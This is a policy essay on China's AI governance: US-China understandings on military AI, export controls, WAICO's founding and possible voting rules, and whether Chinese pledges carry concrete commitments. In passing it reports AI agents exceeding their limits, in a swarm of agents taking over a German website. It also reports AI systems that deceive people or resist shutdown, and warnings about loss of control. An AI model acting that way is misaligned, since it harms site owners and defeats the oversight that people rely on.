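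Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, much as Sun had hoped. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xinhua reported Xi saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Without a written text, it is unclear which actions count as "major", and each side could later remember the agreement differently.

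### Export controls, secrecy and proof

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which was almost exactly what Xiao had asked governments not to do. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks at the meeting. The leaders had many other reasons to meet, so this is only modest evidence that safety talks can continue during a dispute over chips. Technical exchanges among scientists may be easier to disrupt than a summit.

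According to a Reuters report on the September talks carried by ThePrint, American officials worried that a future Chinese model could carry out cyberattacks. They also wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models through "distillation", or training one model on the output of another. A developer that suspects its rival of copying will be slow to share how its models work, even for the sake of safety. Xiao does not address this directly, but she proposes meeting online or in third countries, and wants governments to ensure that participating researchers don't face trouble with later travel or academic exchanges.

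Qi is the least optimistic of the group about mistrust. He thinks both states want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour, whereas two states that only wanted to protect what they had could in principle reassure each other. He writes that they may "win the race but lose security". He accepts that recognising a common danger is not enough to stop the race, but hopes that dialogue, narrow channels and joint research will slow it.

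The scholars say least about verification. Sun writes that the two countries find it difficult to be open about nuclear weapons, and that problems of verification and trust hinder arms-control talks. He would therefore build on principles already agreed for military matters and do most of the practical work in civilian areas.

This makes sense for measures that neither side gains by breaking. A government that ignores its own hotline loses the chance to explain its accidents, so it has reason to answer it even without inspectors. The same is partly true of common tests, because a developer gains from a better way to find faults in its own model, though it may hide a bad result. But each side would gain by secretly breaking an agreement to delay a profitable or militarily useful system, as the countries in the earlier ten-country example gained by holding back.

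The measures that these scholars describe in most detail would therefore mainly keep an accident from becoming a conflict, and would do less to prevent the accident itself. To prevent one, the two governments would need limits on frontier models that each could verify. The scientists, who called in Venice for research on verification, have taken that problem further than the scholars of international politics.

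### Two states and a shared future

Two governments could do all of this by themselves, which is awkward for an argument that begins with the whole of humanity. Xiao never mentions the shared future in either article, and Qi mentions it only once, when he summarises the official Chinese position on military AI. The scholars mostly argue instead that both countries would suffer from the same accidents. Edelman of Brookings, an American participant in the Tsinghua talks, made the same case when he said that the talks rest on mutual interest and not on mutual trust, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

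Sun wants China and the United States to bring AI "as a global public good" into UN programmes on disaster warning, infectious disease, farming and education. When he turns to loss of control and terrorism, he instead calls the two countries "co-risk bearers". He denies wanting a "G2", a world run by two powers, but says that their capabilities give them greater responsibilities. In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argue more bluntly that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring about an effective system.

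The claim about capacity is probably right for frontier models, but it leaves open what the other 191 UN members would get. A warning about a dangerous AI system could be a public good, but it becomes a club good when two governments share it only with each other. They have a reason to do so at first, because the warning may describe a weakness that criminals could use. That reason fades once developers have fixed the weakness. A shorter version without technical details could go to every government immediately.

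ThePrint reports an example from spring 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. The public learned of it from Reuters months later. Because the company is American and the victim was German, a channel between Washington and Beijing would have had no obvious way to get a warning to Germany, the country that most needed it. Cai's condition that cooperation stay open to others would cover such a case if the two governments agreed to warn any country affected by an incident and to give every country a contact point.

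## Do the framings carry concrete commitments?

A promise to warn other countries about a dangerous AI system helps them only if it settles who will send the warning, about what, and how soon. The same is true of any promise that a government makes in the name of a global public good or a shared future. A reader can test one with eight questions:

1. Who has to act?
2. What do they have to do?
3. How much of it?
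4. By when?
5. Who pays, and how much?
6. What legal force does the promise have?
7. Who checks whether they keep it?
8. Does it restrain China's own frontier developers?

"We will promote AI for good" answers almost none of these questions. "Our science ministry will train 100 foreign officials to test AI models by December 2027, and will pay their travel" answers most of them, and anyone can later count the officials. A text that fails the test can still be useful, because governments often agree on principles before they agree on duties, but it doesn't yet commit anyone to something they could fail to do.

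The weakest-link problem raises the question about China's own developers because China is one of the few countries that train frontier models. In a July 2026 Fudan report on the year since China's Action Plan, Yao and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. If the gap is that small, the care Chinese developers take before they release a model may matter more to the rest of the world than anything China could give away.

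### Seven texts and a set of company promises

The next two tables apply the questions to the main official texts and pledges, in order of date. They also include Chinese companies' safety commitments, since developers made those promises themselves.

| Text or pledge | Who has to act | What they have to do | How much, and by when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | All countries | Follow broad principles | Not set | Not set |
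| UN resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | UN members, by encouragement | Help developing countries with AI | Not set | Not set |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Governments, companies and others | Cooperate on 13 groups of proposals | Not set | Not set |
| Company safety commitments, updated July 2025 | 22 Chinese companies | Run safety teams, test models, protect data | Not set | The companies |
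| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Developers and providers in China | Manage risks, including loss of control | Not set | Whoever follows it |
| Xi's pledges, July 2026 | China | Train people, build six centres, share a weather-warning system | 5,000 places and 30 countries in five years | China, at a cost that reports do not give |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Member states | Cooperate through a new organisation | Depends on later decisions | Depends on the founding agreement |
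| US-China channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Warn each other of AI incidents | No time limit for a warning | The two governments |

| Text or pledge | Legal force | Who checks | Does it restrain Chinese frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | None | Nobody | No |
| UN resolution | A recommendation | The secretary-general, who reports on needs and not on donors | No |
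| Action Plan | None | Nobody named when it came out | No |
| Company commitments | Voluntary | A government research institute collects examples | As far as each company chooses |
| Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Nobody, unless regulators turn it into rules | As far as each company chooses |
| Xi's pledges | A political promise | Recipients can count what arrives | No |
| WAICO | A treaty, for states that ratify it | Depends on the founding agreement | None of its reported aims does |
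| US-China channel | A political understanding | Each government judges the other | No, it covers warnings only |

Only Xi's pledges include both an amount and a deadline, and they commit the Chinese state but not its developers. They are also cheap. If each of the 5,000 training places cost 10,000 dollars, an invented but generous figure, the programme would cost 50 million dollars in total, or 10 million a year. That is about 0.006% of the value of China's core AI industries, which Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts at about 175 billion dollars in 2025. China may well keep the promise, and the people it trains will benefit, but spending this little does not show that it would accept a larger sacrifice for safety.

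The company commitments come closest to restraint. Concordia AI reports that five firms, including the security company Sangfor and the phone maker Vivo, joined the original 17 in July 2025. The updated text adds a promise to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields" but doesn't define those risks, and it no longer mentions AI agents and robots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, has published summaries of 43 ways companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any single company does. The text sets no level of danger above which a company must hold a model back, so a signatory could keep every promise and still release any model.

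The Action Plan includes the most specific safety proposals of any Chinese diplomatic text, but its weakness is that it came out under the name of the World AI Conference and not directly from the central government.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

WAICO is the only entry with the legal form of a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025, when he opened that year's conference. According to Concordia AI, official media then reported that the organisation would be provisionally based in Shanghai and have three goals: cooperation on innovation, inclusive development, and better coordination of governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, invited other countries to help with the initial design. According to CGTN (2026), China's official reasons are to practise multilateralism and to answer the Global South's call to close the digital and AI divide.

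Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. In June 2026 Chinese officials were still speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement together on 16 July. *China Plants The Flag*, in the newsletter AI Central, suggests that the joint signing followed considerable behind-the-scenes work by Chinese diplomats.

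AI Central counts ten African members, including South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, and twelve Asian ones, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. Brazil, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed, but no major Western democracy did. On 31 July, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in the presence of a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

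This is a respectable start for a new body, but about four times as many countries, 143, co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity building. Joining an organisation, unlike supporting a resolution, may require fees and staff and may annoy Washington. Some of the missing countries may just be slow to join. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Many governments were therefore interested enough to send representatives but not yet ready to sign.

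The agreement's stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. The RCC, an organisation of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). They include more international cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, wider access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO isn't part of the UN, although António Guterres came to Shanghai and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

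An organisation's aims are a poor guide to what it can make its members do, which depends on its organs, budget, voting rule and powers. Xinhua's report on the founding mentions none of these. The voting rule matters most for the question about China's developers, because China is probably the only member whose companies train models near the frontier. It would matter, for example, if the other members wanted those companies to send them safety reports and the agreement allowed the organisation to require this.

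| Voting rule among 34 members | Could the others require Chinese safety reports? |
|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Yes, with 18 votes |
| Consensus | Only if China agrees |
| Votes in proportion to contributions | Only if China agrees, should it pay half the budget or more |

Under the majority rule, WAICO could give exposed countries the claim on a frontier state that Chinese scholars' arguments about equal participation seem to imply. The other two rules would leave the decision to China. Even under the majority rule, members that depend on China for chips, loans or training places might not want to vote against it. The United States has stayed out, so no WAICO vote could address the other half of the weakest-link problem.

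A signature usually shows that a government intends to be bound by a treaty, but the treaty binds it only after it ratifies and enough other states have done so. Xinhua describes WAICO as already created, but whether it legally existed from that day depends on the agreement's clause on entry into force. The July ceremonies collected signatures, so the next signs of progress would be ratifications, a first budget and a first decision that requires some member to give something up.

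According to AI Central's summary of a June 2026 study, researchers compared WAICO with fifteen existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda. That supports China's claim to be filling a gap. But the researchers worked a month before the signing, so they can only have compared the existing bodies with a plan for WAICO. The summary doesn't include their findings on the other seven bodies, and the study compared the organisations' agendas, not their achievements.

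### A year after the Action Plan

Yao and colleagues claim that since the Action Plan appeared, global AI governance has moved from principles to institutions, capacity building and projects. They published their review at the 2026 World AI Conference, where Xi made his pledges, so they had good reason to present the year favourably. The gaps in their account are therefore more informative than the praise.

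The report's list of Chinese achievements has four headings, and none of them is safety, although an earlier part of the report spends several pages on AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Many entries describe agreements to cooperate, such as a memorandum with the African Union on joint research. Others describe working systems, such as China's weather service, which supplies more than 100 kinds of data product to 153 countries and territories.

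The Action Plan's own safety proposals, as Concordia AI lists them, offer a fairer measure of progress, and most have made little headway.

| Proposal in the Action Plan, July 2025 | What Yao and colleagues report in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared platforms and mutual recognition for safety tests | Cooperation on evaluation tools is still something to seek |
| A global framework for sharing information on threats | China "should" promote such a mechanism |
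| Emergency response | Ministers from China and ASEAN agreed to promote a network that would include it |
| Safety guidelines and compliance rules for open-source models | Counts of models and downloads, and technical standards, but no safety rules |
| Early launch of the UN's scientific panel and dialogue | Both exist |

The UN bodies are the clearest success, though the General Assembly set them up and China was one supporter among many. The threat-sharing framework is the clearest disappointment, because the review recommends in 2026 what the plan already proposed in 2025. One year is short for international cooperation, and a government could reasonably begin with easier things. But Yao and colleagues write that safety has lost ground in national policies around the world as governments turn to development. They blame this mainly on the United States and other Western countries, which,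 they note, renamed their AI safety institutes. By their own account, Chinese policy also emphasizes development.

Their recommendations go further than their record of achievements. They advise governments to give up on a single global framework for now and seek "reciprocal negative constraints", in which each side promises not to do something. They want international red lines against highly autonomous systems that escape control, misjudgement by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on space systems, power grids and financial networks, with ways to trace who crossed a line. Few Chinese scholars of international politics ask for as much restraint. Yet they rely on "the international community", which has no legislature, to draw these lines, and they accept as a practical need that China and the United States both avoid early laws to leave room for innovation.

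### Do the scholars name an actor, an instrument and a cost?

A scholar can't commit a government to anything, so it would be unfair to apply the full test to a journal article. But a serious proposal should specify who would act, how, and what they would have to give up. The table covers five sets of proposals from the Chinese debate. They are not a representative sample, and the last comes from the Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS.

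| Proposals by | Actor | Instrument | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu | Developed countries, for aid; otherwise states in general | Dialogue, UN mechanisms, technical help | None given |
| Shen and Chenxu, on law | China's lawmakers and negotiators | Principles in a future AI law; trade rules on standards | None given |
| Yao and colleagues | China, for aid; the international community, for red lines | Computing centres, training, threat-sharing | Joint funding for some centres, with no sum |
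| Xiao, on the US-China dialogue | The two governments | A joint technical group, contact points | No new sanctions just before talks |
| IDAIS scientists | Leading developers and governments | Safety cases, safety funds | A third of AI research budgets |

All five name some actor and some instrument. Only the scientists give a figure for what their proposal would require, though Xiao at least asks each government to give something up. The scholars who write most about shared security and public goods don't say what anyone would have to contribute or give up.

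Liu and Xu rightly complain that the rules for AI security consist of consensus on principles, guidelines, initiatives and recommended practices, which lack strong enforcement and so fail to win general compliance. But the first item on their list of China's contributions is the issuing of "initiatives and guidelines", which they count as proof of responsibility. By their own standard, the Action Plan and Framework 2.0 have the same weakness. For rules within China, they prefer flexibility, and they quote with approval the view that rules on data and algorithms should leave room for the technology to change.

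### Can soft law become hard law?

In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school give the best defence in this debate of "soft law", meaning rules without binding force. They agree that soft rules for AI lack force. The main sources of international law are treaties, custom and general principles. No worldwide treaty on AI exists, and custom forms slowly because states have to follow a rule in practice and believe that the law requires it. Some jurists have argued that custom can form almost at once, but Shen and Chenxu reply that even "instant" custom needs this belief, which states don't yet have about AI.

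They still see soft law as a "ferryman" that can carry a rule across to binding law. In the route they describe, experts first write a voluntary international standard, for instance on how to test an AI product. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to base their regulations on international standards, so governments that regulate AI have a reason to write the standard into national law, which makes it binding.

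The route is plausible, but it suits ordinary products better than frontier models. The trade agreement covers goods, and Shen and Chenxu themselves point out that the organisation's old division between goods and services fits AI badly. More importantly, trade rules discourage governments from regulating in ways that discriminate against foreigners, but don't require them to regulate at all. If neither China nor the United States limits the release of dangerous models, there will be no regulations for a common standard to apply to.

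Chinese law is the more direct route to concrete commitments. Shen and Chenxu praise the Initiative for declaring China's principles "in the form of domestic law", but a few pages later they admit that its main points, such as safety, ethics and the protection of rights, are not yet in China's specific domestic laws. The second statement is more accurate, since a Chinese regulator can't fine a company for breaching a diplomatic text. China has no general AI law, and instead applies its laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity together with rules for particular uses. Shen and Chenxu propose that a future law open with the internationally agreed principles, which would then guide the rules for each use.

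China could regulate quickly if it wanted to. Shen and Chenxu say its 2023 rules on generative AI services went from public consultation to implementation in only about three months. They rightly present this speed as a strength of the Chinese system, but it also makes slow lawmaking a poor excuse for the lack of a binding limit on frontier models. Either officials don't yet think a limit is necessary, or they don't want to hold Chinese companies back while American companies go ahead.

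### A European treaty on the same test

Chinese texts promise little, but this is not unusual. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Shen and Chenxu call it the world's first legally binding international treaty on AI, and their analysis of its wording is detailed enough to compare it with the Chinese texts.

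| Question | Framework Convention |
|---|---|
| Who has to act? | States that ratify |
| What do they have to do? | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law; assess risks; provide remedies |
| How much, and by when? | Not set |
| Who pays? | Each state, in practice |
| What legal force? | Binding on members once in force, which it was not yet in October 2025 |
| Who checks? | A follow-up mechanism between the member states |
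| Does it restrain frontier developers? | Only through national laws, and only as far as these go |

The convention has more legal force than the Initiative and the Action Plan and stronger provisions for checking compliance, but it is weaker than Xi's pledges on specific numbers. Shen and Chenxu call it a weak treaty, hardly more than an upgraded initiative, because many of its duties are qualified by words like "encourage", "as appropriate" and "endeavour", and a state's own law sets the terms on which it fulfils them. They want China to have more influence over international rules, which gives them a reason to disparage a European rival, but readers can check the wording themselves. If vague verbs make a binding treaty weak, a non-binding text with the same verbs is weaker still.

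The European Union's AI Act binds companies, with duties that increase with the risk of the system. The EU can enforce the act, which supports the view that restraint on developers has to come from governments with power over them. A Chinese AI law with comparable duties for frontier models would count for more on the test than all the diplomatic texts in the tables combined.

### Why does the language outrun the commitments?

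One explanation is that Chinese leaders and scholars mean what they say, and that concrete duties will take time. Some evidence supports this. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI risk that July with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Concern about loss of control has therefore reached people close to the leadership, and it also appears in Framework 2.0 and its successor, which are official guidance mainly for Chinese readers.

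Another explanation is that China wants influence over the rules. Foreign critics often say so, and Chinese scholars openly say it too. Shen and Chenxu want China to "export" domestic laws that work well into international law, because a country with tested rules at home has an advantage in negotiations abroad. They describe the Initiative as part of a "diffusion first" strategy, in which Chinese AI spreads to developing economies before specific international rules exist. Yao and colleagues say China and the United States both settle their tests and compliance models at home and then try to draw other countries into them. Neither group thinks this makes China's principles insincere. People who believe in a rule usually want others to follow it, and European officials also hope their rules will spread.

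A third explanation is that much of the language is convention. Chinese officials and scholars attach the phrase "shared future" to almost everything, including a Chinese-Pakistani action plan on software, 5G and cloud computing, which Yao and colleagues mention. *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in China Today, describes the 5,000 training places and the weather-warning system as "investments in a shared future". One way to test for convention is to delete the phrase and see whether the argument changes. Shen and Chenxu make their whole case for Chinese legal leadership without it. Liu and Xu use it when they introduce China's practice and again in their last sentence, but most of their specific proposals would be the same without it.

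The wording of "public good" is similarly loose. Xi said that AI "can be" an international public good, while the English text of the Action Plan in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as one. The translation may explain the difference, but the change in wording didn't alter anyone's duties.

The explanations can all be true at once, for different people or even for the same person. Telling which matters most requires evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Suppose a reader starts by giving each explanation an equal chance and then learns one of three things. The percentages are invented.

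| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the principle is sincere | If the aim is influence | If the language is convention | The reader's view afterwards (sincere / influence / convention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China issues another statement of principles | 90% | 95% | 95% | 32% / 34% / 34% |
| China pays for help to developing countries | 60% | 60% | 10% | 46% / 46% / 8% |
| China lets outsiders check one of its frontier models | 30% | 5% | 1% | 83% / 14% / 3% |

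Counting official documents proves little in either direction about whether the framings are more than convention. Paid help is strong evidence that they are, and the record of it is fairly good, because the workshops took place and the weather system is running in several countries. But a government would pay for training whether it wanted to help poorer countries or to win their votes, so the record can't show which motive explains the help.

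Other evidence could help show China's motives. On development, useful signs would be whether Chinese help also goes to countries that vote against China or buy American systems, whether the courses teach officials to find faults in Chinese models, and whether China pays into funds that it doesn't control. On safety, they would be whether Chinese law comes to include a limit that a Chinese developer has to obey against its own interests, and whether China accepts a voting rule in WAICO that would let the other members ask it for something it doesn't want to give. The tables show that China's promises have so far been firmest where they win it partners and vaguest where they would slow its developers. A government that sincerely cares about development and only mildly about catastrophic risk would behave in much the same way, and so would one that fears losing a race. The UN fund for AI that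 the General Assembly is considering may provide an early test of the motive for the aid, because a donor to a common fund probably has less say over who receives the money, and gets less of the credit, than the host of an organisation in Shanghai.
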